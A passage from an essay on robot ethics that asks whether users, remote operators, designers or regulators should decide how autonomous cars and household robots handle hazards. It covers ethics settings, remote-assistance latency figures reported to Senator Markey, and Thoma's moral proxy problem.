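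This argument is harder to make because the passenger chooses the setting before the crash. Contissa and colleagues accept that, having decided beforehand whether the car would stay on course, he can't excuse himself as a driver might by distinguishing between killing people and letting them die. But they think he may still be able to plead necessity, because his life is at stake in the crash and he anticipated this when he set the knob. A court might reply that he was in no danger when he set it in his driveway. In their slides, Contissa and colleagues leave open when an egoist setting would protect a passenger from liability.

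Proportionality also limits the passenger's choice. If a passenger set the knob to 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 10% risk (0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, against 0.05 × 1 = 0.05). Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They want regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness to allow, so the passenger would choose only within a range set by others. If the knob permitted an illegal choice, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well.

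### Preferences inferred from behaviour

Few people could say whether their own life is worth 1.4 times a stranger's, so an alternative is for software to infer what people value from what they do. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, argue that cars do not need ethics of their own. A car should obey the law where it settles a question, as with stop signs, and leave other questions, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, to its owner. The difficulty is finding a way for owners to guide their cars.

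They propose an "ethics bot", a program that analyses a person's records and passes the values it finds to all their devices. If someone buys recycled paper, drives a hybrid car and gives money to an environmental charity, the bot might set their car to buy cleaner fuel and use the air conditioning only on hot days. The owner can override it. They expect the bot to work better than long menus, because people tire of making choices and end up considering only one or two features. A simple precedent is a thermostat that monitored a household for a week and then set the temperature automatically. When it saved energy by holding the temperature up to two degrees away from what people preferred, many rejected the change.

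An ethics bot observes what people do, which can be more reliable than what they say about themselves. Someone may claim to go to church every week when their car is usually at the golf course. But the bot cannot tell from this whether they have lost their faith or feel guilty every Sunday and wish they were more disciplined. The difference matters on Frankfurt's theory of personal autonomy, because a bot that copied the golfer's conduct might reproduce a weakness the golfer wants to overcome.

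Etzioni and Etzioni also object that dangerous situations are too rare for a car to learn ethics by watching its driver. In the United States in 2013, there were 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a car would have to follow one person for several lifetimes. Combining data from millions of drivers would provide more cases, but the car would learn what is common rather than what is ethical, and might learn to speed and tailgate. An ethics bot avoids the shortage only by drawing conclusions from other parts of its owner's life, and a preference for recycled paper is weak evidence of whether the owner would swerve to avoid a child.

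*A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob* (Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020) simulates a car that learns where to set its own knob. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best performers in a population, to train neural networks on the results of collisions. The car learns from many more crashes than a person could experience. But the method looks for a compromise between passengers' ethical preferences and social values, and nobody can tell from the outcome of a collision how much weight each deserves. Somebody has to build those weights into the measure of success.

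Household robots can learn from more direct evidence. A user can demonstrate a task, correct the robot's movements, or tell it which of two movements she prefers. But a demonstration shows a movement, not the reason for it. If the user steers the tea robot round the rug, she may be protecting the rug or the cat that usually sleeps on it. The right route is the same in both cases until the cat moves to the sofa, when the robot can cross the rug only if she was protecting the cat.

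### When a setting meets a case

Even a setting the user chose may not cover the situation. If she ranked the cat above the carpet, the robot can't use that ranking to decide whether to brake when braking would throw the tea towards a child. The ideal proxy in Millar's account only passes on the user's wishes, but here she has no wish to pass on. A relative would draw on years of knowing her to judge what she would have wanted, while a robot would extrapolate from her other settings by a method its designers chose. The further it has to extrapolate, the less the decision reflects her own choice.

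Defaults raise a different problem because the user may never have made the type decision. Millar thinks a robot running on an unexplained default may lack its user's informed consent. He proposes that designers require users to switch on morally important functions explicitly. But a user who clicks through a long list of questions just to get the robot working has not really decided each one. Millar's later article gives a partial answer by proposing that the amount of scrutiny match the possible harm. A robot might require an answer about children and animals but leave the user to find the route settings if she wants them. The designers would still decide which questions were important enough to ask.

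A setting also applies a decision made in calm conditions to an emergency. This can be an advantage, because people often know their values better when they are not frightened or angry. Etzioni and Etzioni suggest that drivers could use an ethics bot to bind themselves in advance, so that the car would not act on their road rage, much as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. Suppose Mia set a limit of two drinks while sober, then asks the robot for a third that evening. The robot has to go against one of her decisions. The requirement that consent be ongoing favours the later one, unless the alcohol has impaired her judgment so much that she can no longer give or withdraw consent.

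Users have no time to make a new decision in a crash, and they may have chosen the setting with a different situation in mind. A man who lives alone might set the knob to altruist because he is willing to die for a stranger, then forget about it when he drives his sister's children to school. The altruist setting sacrifices everyone in the car. Contissa and colleagues want passengers to be able to change the knob when a child is on board, but this helps only if they remember to do so.

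People's values can also change while a setting stays the same. Jane accepted her defibrillator when she was otherwise healthy and wanted it turned off when she was dying. Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, describe a real patient who asked doctors to remove his defibrillator. It had saved his life at least twice, and the doctors warned him that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. They judged him competent to decide, yet the consultation lasted more than eight months. Removing an implant is much more serious than turning a knob, but the case shows that other people may be slow to act on a change of mind they think is a mistake.

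Millar accepts that devices should guard against accidental changes to their settings, but he objects to safeguards that stop a competent user from making deliberate ones, such as requiring an expert to make the change. A robot could also ask its user to confirm important settings once a year. This would catch some changes of mind, but not one that happened the day before the robot acted on the setting.

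### Lin's objection

Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, argues against letting users adjust their cars' ethics. In a survey he reports, 44% of respondents wanted a personal setting and 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide. Some of his figures come from reader polls by Robohub, a robotics website, so they may not represent most drivers. Lin thinks a setting would be a mistake even if people wanted one.

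Lin argues that a setting might not protect manufacturers from blame. He imagines a car that lets its owner choose to save rich people over poor people, or Christians over Muslims. A victim could sue the company for writing an algorithm that made her a target and for letting the owner run it. He thinks the same applies to less offensive options, since protecting one group in an unavoidable crash means targeting another. A car that valued its owner's life above those of twenty strangers would also offend many people.

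The knob's designers can answer some of this, because their version compares the passenger with everyone else and has no position for religion or wealth. The law also may already excuse someone who sacrifices a stranger to save their own life, but it does not excuse someone who picks victims by religion. In *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics*, Millar (2014) suggests treating a manufacturer's failure to obtain informed consent in morally serious situations as a kind of product defect, which could make a company liable for leaving the setting out. He concedes that ethics settings might lead to complicated new lawsuits, as informed consent did in healthcare, but he expects lawsuits whatever designers do.

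Lin also argues that a setting only moves responsibility from the company to the customer, who must then decide which ethical code to live with. Millar could accept this, because he wants users to have that responsibility. But users may not be equipped for it. A car buyer may have only a salesperson and a touchscreen to explain the options, while a patient giving informed consent usually has a doctor.

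Lin's most serious charge is that a setting makes harm premeditated. People may excuse a driver who swerves into a child to save himself, because he reacted in a fraction of a second and barely made a decision. A passenger who chose the egoist setting knew in advance that the car would, if necessary, hit someone else to protect him. Lin says that such a passenger intends this, and he compares the difference between the two cases to the difference between manslaughter and murder.

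This probably overstates the case. The passenger hopes there will be no crash, and foreseeing that a setting might lead to someone's death is different from wanting that person dead. The defence of necessity, if it applies, would also excuse some deliberate choices. But Lin is right that the passenger loses the excuse of having had no time to think, because he understood the setting and chose it before the crash, and those same facts make the choice his.

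In *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, an article excerpted on a Stanford website, Lin distinguishes between ethics that programmers decide beforehand, which involve forethought, and behaviour that a machine learns, which does not. If a car learned an egoist setting from its passenger's driving, the passenger could say that he never planned to put a stranger at risk. But he could not also say that the setting expressed his decision, unless he had looked at what the car had learned and chosen to keep it.

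## Users who choose in real time by remote control

Much can change between when a user chooses a setting and when the robot acts on it, so someone might conclude that a choice is certainly hers only if she makes it in real time. On this view, the woman in the chair should see the cat through the robot's camera and decide for herself whether to brake.

A user who steers a robot by remote control can change what it does and has a fair idea of where it will go, so remote control seems to pass the tests that autonomous braking failed. The robot is then much like the ball-shooting machine in Himmelreich's example, which Jim controls from his brain and whose movements count as Jim's action. We wouldn't ask whether such a robot chose to swerve, just as we don't ask this about a wheelchair with a joystick.

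But a person can decide on the spot without thinking. Formosa and Ryan's point about drivers who react on instinct also applies to someone holding a joystick. If the cat startles her and she jerks the robot towards the child, the movement is hers, but it may conflict with what she cares about. The case for deciding on the spot is therefore stronger when she has several seconds to think, as when she chooses which way to steer the robot round the sofa.

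### Steering, waypoints and remote assistance

How much the user decides also depends on how she intervenes. She can steer the robot directly, which is remote control in the strict sense. She can set waypoints, which are places the robot must pass through, and let its software work out the movements between them. Or the robot can ask her a question when it has a problem and carry on once she has answered, which is called remote assistance. On the tea errand, the decisions might divide like this:

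| Arrangement | What the user does | What she decides | What she leaves to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct steering | Moves a joystick while watching the camera picture | The route, the speed, and when to brake or swerve | Keeping its balance, and staying within the engineers' limits |
| Waypoints | Marks points on a map of the room | The rough route, such as which side of the child to pass | The path between the points, the speed, and braking for the cat |
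| Remote assistance | Answers when the robot stops and asks | Whether the grey shape on the floor is a cat or a cushion | When to ask, every movement, and often whether to act on her answer |

She can decide how to respond to the running cat only if she is steering the robot directly. She can keep the robot away from the child by setting a waypoint on the far side of the sofa, but she makes that choice before the cat appears. Remote assistance works only if the robot detects the problem early enough to stop and ask. Its designers have to decide beforehand which problems justify a question, so that the robot doesn't annoy her by asking about every cushion but does ask when it might otherwise run over a sleeping cat.

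Companies that run self-driving vehicles use all of these arrangements. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven of them what their remote staff do. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes one of the more limited versions, in which staff can advise the company's driverless trucks about something like an unusual road closure but cannot drive them. When one of Motional's vehicles meets a confusing situation, it stops and proposes a plan. A remote agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blocked pick-up area. Both companies said the vehicle's software follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely.

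Tesla allows its staff to do more. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, remote operators can change a robotaxi's waypoints or path and, as a last resort, drive it. When they drive, they must start from a standstill and stay at or below 10 mph, and the vehicle accepts their commands only after checking the connection and its own systems. Even direct driving therefore depends on type decisions by engineers, who have settled when a person may drive and how fast.

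### How delay limits remote control

A remote operator sees the scene slightly late, and the operator's commands take more time to reach the vehicle. Suppose the link adds 0.2 seconds in total and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 13.9 metres per second, so it travels 2.8 metres during the link delay and 20.8 metres during the operator's reaction, a total of 23.6 metres before it starts to brake.

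Household robots are much slower. 1X's humanoid robot NEO walks at 2.5 mph, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. The table compares this speed with a car at 50 km/h and a Tesla at the top speed for remote driving.

| Vehicle or robot | Distance per second | Link delay (0.2 s) | Human reaction (1.5 s) | Total before braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
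| Car at 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 2.8 m | 20.8 m | 23.6 m |
| Car at 10 mph | 4.5 m | 0.9 m | 6.7 m | 7.6 m |
| Household robot at 2.5 mph | 1.1 m | 0.2 m | 1.7 m | 1.9 m |

The robot travels nearly two metres before the user's command takes effect, so if the cat runs out one metre ahead, the robot will reach it before she can make it brake. To start braking within that metre, she would have to keep the robot below about 0.6 metres per second, roughly half its normal walking speed, and carrying the tea across the room would take about twice as long. A faster connection would hardly help, because almost 90% of the delay is her reaction time. If the robot's own sensors could trigger the brakes within a tenth of a second, it would travel only about 11 centimetres before braking.

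The companies that answered Markey gave some figures for their own links, which appear in their letters and in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. That report also draws on later correspondence. Waymo also published its figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). The distances below are calculated for a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h.

| Company | Reported one-way delay | Distance travelled in that time |
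|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 1.4–1.9 m, at worst 6.9 m |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms (median) | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back | 4.2 m and 1.1 m |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | 4.6 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures, although Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive at up to 10 mph. A remote driver has to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to go back, so Motional's two delays would add up to 0.38 seconds, or 5.3 metres of travel. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

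Markey's office also treats the longer delays as a serious safety risk for remote assistance. This is less convincing, because the companies do not rely on remote staff to avoid collisions. Waymo told Markey in a letter that getting an answer takes "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to look at the scene, so an extra tenth of a second on the line to the Philippines makes little difference. Delay is a good reason not to let people steer cars remotely at ordinary road speeds, but it has little bearing on whether a stationary car gets good advice.

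There is much less public evidence on how well the operators do their jobs. Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and how long they take to handle each request, but did not give the results in its letter. Motional said that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Both companies were reporting on themselves to a senator who had already raised safety concerns.

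### Remote assistance for robotaxis

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. About half of its agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. By October the commercial fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026).

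Waymo's agents answer individual requests from vehicles rather than following a journey from start to finish. The system passes each request to an available agent with the right training, who answers it and returns to the pool. The vehicle keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the problem before any answer arrives. Agents may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police and passengers.

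The passenger has very little part in these decisions. Someone who asks to go to the station has not asked for a particular way round a parked lorry, and the agent who suggests one may know nothing about her beyond what the task requires. At Tesla, a passenger can ask for help and tell an operator what she wants, but the operator works for the company and follows its procedures.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff change what a vehicle does. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its system because vehicles resolve most of them alone, and it treats the figures as a trade secret. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Whether the total number of interactions has risen or fallen is unclear from these percentages.

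The companies also disagree with some of their critics about what to call this work. Waymo says its staff give advice and do not drive. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its human helpers are safe in combination. Waymo does have a tool close to remote driving, which lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. In February the company said it had used the tool only in training.

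The distinction between advising and driving may matter less than Waymo suggests. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant never touched the controls, but the mistake still affected where the car went. A vehicle can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way, but it is much less able to check the answer to a question its software could not settle with confidence. Markey's office raises the possibility that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence played a part, but it does not know whether either did.

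A 2026 California act, SB 1246, will require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a US driving licence. Infobae reports that the act takes effect in July 2028 and distinguishes these drivers from assistants who send guidance or commands without taking direct control. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defined an assistant as someone who can give a stuck vehicle information or advice, tell it to fall back to a low-risk state, and give it "revised goals or tasks". Revising a vehicle's goals could take more of the decision away from a passenger than steering it for a few metres, because the destination was the only thing the passenger chose.

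Since a 2021 amendment, Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve manoeuvres for an autonomous vehicle or deactivate it. Suppose a lorry has broken down and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle must make a safe stop (the low-risk state it enters when it cannot continue by itself) and propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. Even if the supervisor approves a manoeuvre, the vehicle must refuse to carry it out if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor must contact the passengers after a safe stop, but the law gives the supervisor the decision about crossing the line.

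These rules ensure that a human can make certain decisions, but they do not give those decisions to the passenger. Remote staff also serve people outside the vehicle. California state senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, wants police officers, firefighters and paramedics to have a direct line to someone who can act when a driverless car blocks their way (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor*). A passenger in a hurry might want the car to stay where it is, but the operator would be right to move it for an ambulance.

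### Household robots operated by company staff

A remote operator in a home has a more personal role, because there are many reasonable ways to do housework and people care how theirs is done. 1X opened pre-orders for its NEO robot in October 2025. CHIP.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that NEO should reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X advertises it as autonomous by default, but remote operators will do a good deal of its work at first.

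A remote operator performed every task when the *Wall Street Journal* tried 1X's NEO robot, according to DroneXL (2025). SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled all the robot's movements. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. This trial may not reflect how well the robot works when customers receive it, but 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that human operators will do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports.

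1X calls this arrangement Expert Mode. The owner schedules a session for a chore the robot cannot do, then gives the operator access by voice or phone. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees the home through two cameras in the robot's head. Lights on the robot's ears change colour so that people nearby know someone is controlling it. The owner can forbid rooms, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture. SMARTmania points out that the robot will not enter a forbidden room at all, so it cannot clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to operators.

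The owner chooses the chore, the time and the rooms, while the operator decides how to do it. Suppose the owner asks for a tidy kitchen and there are letters on the table. The operator might stack them, put them in a drawer, or leave them alone. A human other than the owner makes each of these decisions. The owner is in much the same position as someone who hires a cleaner. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that defenders of such robots make this comparison. People who hire cleaners accept that someone else will decide where to put the letters, and they can complain if they dislike the result.

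Millar asks on whose behalf a robot acts. An operator tidying the kitchen acts for the owner, much as the nurse acts for the patient who agreed to a course of treatment. But the operator also works for 1X, which uses the sessions to train its software. Børnich has said that the company cannot improve the product without customers' data. According to SMARTmania, however, 1X promises that the robot will still work for owners who do not share their data.

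Unlike an ordinary cleaner, an operator also trains the robot in each session, so NEO should need less help with a similar chore next time. If the operator puts the letters in a drawer, the robot might keep putting them there by itself. A stranger's token decision would then have become something like a type decision, although nobody had chosen it as a rule for that household. The owner could prevent this by checking what the robot had learned, if 1X gave her a convenient way to do it.

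She also has to know that a person is involved. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of what the company's Optimus robots did while serving drinks and chatting with guests, and SMARTmania notes that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. Someone who thinks she is talking to a machine might give it different instructions, or say things she would not say in front of a stranger. NEO's coloured lights partly address this problem. An article in The Robot Report recommends that 1X also market NEO as a way for people to work remotely, with the human providing "the brains". Owners would then at least understand that they were hiring a person.

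An owner who doesn't want a stranger operating the home robot NEO in her house can put on a headset and steer it herself from anywhere in the world. She would then make each decision, but she would also be doing the housework by remote control.

### Control over the robot and control over one's time

Formosa uses the example of Sally, who wants tea while she reads her novel, to raise this objection. He imagines a robot with no autonomy that she has to steer across the room. She would have more control over how it avoided the cat's tail, but she would have to put the book down. Formosa thinks this extra control makes Sally less autonomous, because personal autonomy partly consists in being free to do what one values, and she values reading and has no interest in steering a robot. He therefore considers it too simple to say that she gains autonomy while the robot becomes less useful.

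Formosa's argument holds even if Sally can steer perfectly, because she would still be giving her attention to something that matters to her only as a means to a cup of tea. Driving slowly enough to stop for the cat would take still more of her evening. But the argument only counts against making Sally the operator. A hired operator would leave her free to read too, though a stranger would then be able to look round her living room.

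Formosa thinks people lose autonomy when a robot takes over important ends, or important means that are integral to valuable ends, as when it chooses a child's school. His other examples are a robot that decides whether to tell its owner about a phone call by estimating how important the caller is, and one that picks whom its owner will date. He accepts that better results or a lack of time may sometimes justify the loss.

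Formosa's point about important means makes the limit harder to apply than a simple rule that users keep the ends and hand over the means. Suppose Sally is making tea for a visiting old friend. Pouring it herself may be part of being a good host, and she might happily spend five minutes steering the robot to do it. The movements would be the same as on an ordinary evening, but she would care about making them. He notes that people's sense of autonomy depends partly on some control over how they carry out their choices.

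This suggests a robot that normally works by itself but lets its user take over when she wants to. She could read while it crossed the room and steer it when her friend was there. But while reading, she still could not take over in time to save the cat, because she would first have to look up from her book.

### Which tasks people want to control themselves

If Formosa is right, people should want to steer a robot when the task matters to them and leave it alone otherwise. The household survey by Yang and colleagues is a small test of this. The 21 participants also ranked the four robots for eight household tasks. The researchers left out two tasks that had confused people, and the other six fell into three groups.

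| Tasks | Robots people tended to prefer | Robots they tended to rank last |
|---|---|---|
| Watering plants and fetching the mail | The manufacturer's autonomous robot and the one the user had taught | The two remote-controlled robots |
| Feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother | The robot the user steers | No single pattern reported |
| Preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery | The robot the user steers, by a wide margin | The manufacturer's autonomous robot |

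The results for plants and mail fit Formosa's argument well, since participants did not want to spend their time steering a robot to a letterbox. The results for medicine and allergies fit the limit he puts on it, though for a slightly different reason. Preparing a snack is not an important end in the way choosing a school is, but a mistake could be fatal to someone with an allergy. Participants were responding to risk, which the researchers had deliberately varied, so the survey does not show whether they would also want control over something important but safe.

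In the tasks with the dog and the mother, many participants wanted a human to be in control, and some were content for that human to be a professional. One compared this to hiring a pet sitter, and another thought an ill mother would feel less lonely if a person were operating the robot. But 43% preferred the robot they had taught to the one a professional would steer. About a fifth said they distrusted outside operators, and all of them preferred the robot they had taught. One participant said that robot would represent them better because it had learned from them directly.

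Trust also strongly affected how much control people expected to have. The researchers' model predicts a control rating of 3.4 out of 5 for a robot that the user steers and 2.5 for one the user has taught. It predicts about 1.4 for a robot steered by a professional, but 2.6 if the user fully trusts that person. Participants who fully trusted this stranger therefore expected to feel about as much in control as they would with an autonomous robot they had trained.

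Yang and colleagues conclude that users can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. This may be right, but they also described the robot as having a controller that let its user take over if it did something wrong, and some of the reassurance may have come from that. The study cannot separate the effect of programming from the effect of the controller. Nobody in it had to steer a robot for an hour before deciding whether it was worth the effort, though some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer because they doubted that they could control it well.

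The researchers recommend asking people with physical disabilities, who have more reason than most to use such robots. Earlier work on assistive robots had begun to do this. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues have studied robots that feed people in several papers. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), one of these, asked users with mobility impairments what they preferred. According to Yang and colleagues' summary of research on feeding robots and on navigation aids for blind travellers, users did not want full autonomy and preferred to be in control at particular points in the robot's movement. Collier and colleagues (2025) found that more autonomy improved performance in a robot grasping task, but users felt less in control.

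Someone might want to control part of a task without steering all of it. A person being fed by a robot, for example, probably doesn't care exactly how the fork travels from the plate, but she may care very much when it reaches her mouth, especially if she is still chewing or talking. Steering every mouthful would tire her out and leave no time for conversation. The robot could pick up the food by itself, hold the fork a short distance away, and wait for her to nod.

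## Designers and regulators as the ones who choose

When a feeding robot holds the fork still and waits for a nod, its user decides when to take the bite. But engineers decided, for every robot of that model, how far from the user's mouth the fork would stop and that a nod would count as permission. On one view, these design decisions are the real choices because each one determines what thousands of robots will do, while a nod affects only one bite.

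The tea robot's rule about animals is another example. The woman in the chair may see her robot brake for a cat once a year. If the manufacturer has sold 100,000 of these robots, some of them will brake for cats every day, and the engineers can estimate how many people the spilled tea will scald. The engineers may have good reason to choose a different rule from the one she would choose for her own living room.

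### The moral proxy problem

Millar asks on whose behalf a robot acts. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that the answer is often unclear and calls this the moral proxy problem. A robot might act for what she calls low-level agents, the people who would face the decision if there were no robot. These are usually its users. Or it might act for high-level agents, who can control many robots at once, such as designers, distributors and regulators.

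A car that acts for its passenger should handle a hazard as the passenger would want after thinking it over. If the car acts for a regulator, its designers should add up the effects of many cars handling such hazards the same way.

Thoma mainly asks how designers should frame the decision, and she treats who is responsible for it as a separate question. A company could try to build cars that choose as their passengers would, without giving the passengers any control. Such cars would stand in for the passengers, but most of the responsibility might still lie with the designers.

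When humans drive, nobody has much power to make these decisions for everyone. People often excuse drivers who ignore official guidance in an emergency, and few drivers would let a government tell them exactly when to swerve. The designers of a self-driving car have time to think, and they control what many cars will do.

This affects the design only if the right response to a hazard differs between the two points of view. Thoma argues that it can differ when the outcome is uncertain.

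### One lane change and 100,000 lane changes

In Thoma's main example, a self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway and approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Another car, with two people in it, is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that it will hit and kill the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance that the other car will crash into it, killing both people in that other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

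Staying therefore causes 0.003 × 1 = 0.003 expected deaths, and changing lanes causes 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so a car that minimises expected deaths will change lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, even with time to reflect, because staying rules out killing two people. She considers this neither irrational nor immoral.

Such a driver is risk averse, which means she accepts a worse average result to avoid the worst outcomes. People do the same with money when they take a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. A simple explanation is that the first £100 may be worth more to them than the next £200. That explanation fails for the lane change if the second death is as bad as the first. The driver is then averse to the risk itself. Engineers normally leave no room for that attitude, because they build a machine to get the highest expected score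 on a measure of success they give it.

Now suppose a designer must settle 100,000 such cases with one rule, and their outcomes are independent. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of cases. Thoma gives the expected deaths for 100,000 cases, and the other figures follow from her probabilities.

| Number of cases | Expected deaths if every car stays | Expected deaths if every car changes | Chance that changing causes more deaths than the expected number for staying |
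|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | About 26% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | About 5% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | About one in a million |

With 1,000 cases, a cautious designer might still worry that changing lanes would turn out worse than staying. With 100,000, that outcome is so unlikely that Thoma thinks choosing to stay would be unreasonably risk averse. A driver who faces the situation once has no such assurance, so she can reasonably stay, while the designer has strong reason to make every car change lanes.

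The designer's case depends on both the number of decisions and the size of the advantage. Thoma also describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over 100 such emergencies, the safe option saves 100 people. The gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. If the chance of saving three is only 34%, the gamble saves 102 people on average, but the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is about 46%. Even someone responsible for all 100 emergencies might then prefer the safe option.

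Independence is a strong assumption too, because cars that run the same software can make the same mistake. If the software underestimated the danger of changing lanes, and the true chance of a crash were 0.2%, the expected deaths from changing lanes in 100,000 cases would be 400 instead of 200. Human drivers also misjudge speeds, but they don't all make the same error.

Designers' power over a whole fleet makes errors more dangerous, but it also lets them or a regulator stop every car at once. Waymo recalled 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 over a software issue that could lead them into closed motorway construction zones, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. In November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 in California. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that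 California then banned the company's cars from its freeways and that Waymo suspended motorway driving across the United States.

### Rules that users would want for everyone

Users sometimes have reason to want somebody else to choose for all of them. Thoma reports an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that personal ethics settings in cars could create a collective action problem. Each person might choose a selfish setting, even though everyone would prefer all cars to have a more altruistic one.

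The invented numbers below illustrate the argument using two drivers, Ann and Ben. Each number is a driver's risk of dying in a year, in deaths per million.

| | Ben chooses impartial | Ben chooses selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses impartial** | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 4, Ben 1 |
| **Ann chooses selfish** | Ann 1, Ben 4 | Ann 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben's car is impartial, Ann can cut her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish setting. If his car is selfish, she can cut it from 4 to 3. She is safer with the selfish setting whatever he does, and the same reasoning applies to him. They both choose it, and each faces a risk of 3. Neither can lower that risk alone, because whoever switches back to impartial faces a risk of 4. A law that made the impartial setting mandatory would lower the risk to 2 for both of them.

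Ann and Ben could vote for this law out of self-interest, so a mandatory setting need not go against what users want. This depends on the numbers, though, because if two selfish cars left each driver with a risk of 1.5, the law would put them both in more danger. The table leaves out pedestrians, who have no setting to choose. Protecting them may be a good reason for a mandatory setting, but it is separate from the drivers' own interests.

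Thoma mentions other rules for cars that users might want everyone to follow, such as fuel-efficient driving to limit emissions and coordinated driving to prevent traffic jams. There are fewer such cases in the home. How one household's tea robot treats cats and carpets doesn't affect the risks next door, so this argument gives little reason to standardise that behaviour.

Thoma stresses that her lane-changing case is not a coordination problem. Ben's setting changes Ann's risk, but the behavior of other cars does not affect whether a particular person falls into the road or a particular car crashes. A rule that makes every car change lanes therefore does not improve the options in any one case. It only makes a cautious driver's car do something she would not have chosen, and Thoma concludes that the driver would not endorse the rule.

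She might also accept the rule because she is sometimes a pedestrian herself, or a passenger in someone else's car, and the rule would mean 200 deaths instead of 300. If she were equally likely to be any of the people at risk, it would lower her own chance of dying, whatever her attitude to risk. But the rule replaces deaths on foot with fewer deaths in cars, so someone who drives everywhere might be safer if the cars stayed in lane.

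### What users lose

The main objection to letting designers and regulators choose is that reasonable people disagree about risk. Under the principle of liberal neutrality, governments and powerful companies should not impose one answer to such a question. They could stay neutral by letting each person choose. Cars would then need a personal setting for risk as well as one for how much each life counts.

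Thoma finds this argument promising for cases like the lane change, where users have no shared interest in a common rule. If a setting were impractical, designers could adopt the most cautious attitude a reasonable person might have, as people often do when they choose for someone whose wishes they don't know.

Designers could also ask the public what a car should do in particular dilemmas and build in the typical answer. That answer might depend on how they put the question. The same people might tell the car to stay in its lane when asked about one lane change, but to change lanes when asked about 100,000.

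However, if every user preferred to stay, respecting their preferences would cause 100 more expected deaths over 100,000 cases. A policy that is neutral between drivers may still be unfair to pedestrians, who did not agree to the drivers' attitudes to risk.

The risk to other people also weakens Millar's charge of paternalism. Thoma points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was properly theirs. Mia's drink was probably hers to choose, but it is less obvious that a passenger is entitled to choose which strangers a car endangers.

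Another drawback of high-level control is that users have to live with what their robots do. They sent the car out, and they may witness the crash and remember it for years. A passenger whose car changed lanes and killed two people might find little comfort in the other 99,999 cases. Thoma thinks feeling responsible for an action is a considerable burden for people who had no control over it and no sense that anybody tried to take their views into account.

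Letting users choose moves some of this burden to designers, who would have to release cars knowing that another design would almost certainly kill fewer people. Thoma thinks both solutions have serious drawbacks. She also points out that high-level control would give governments and technology companies power over decisions that many people used to make separately.

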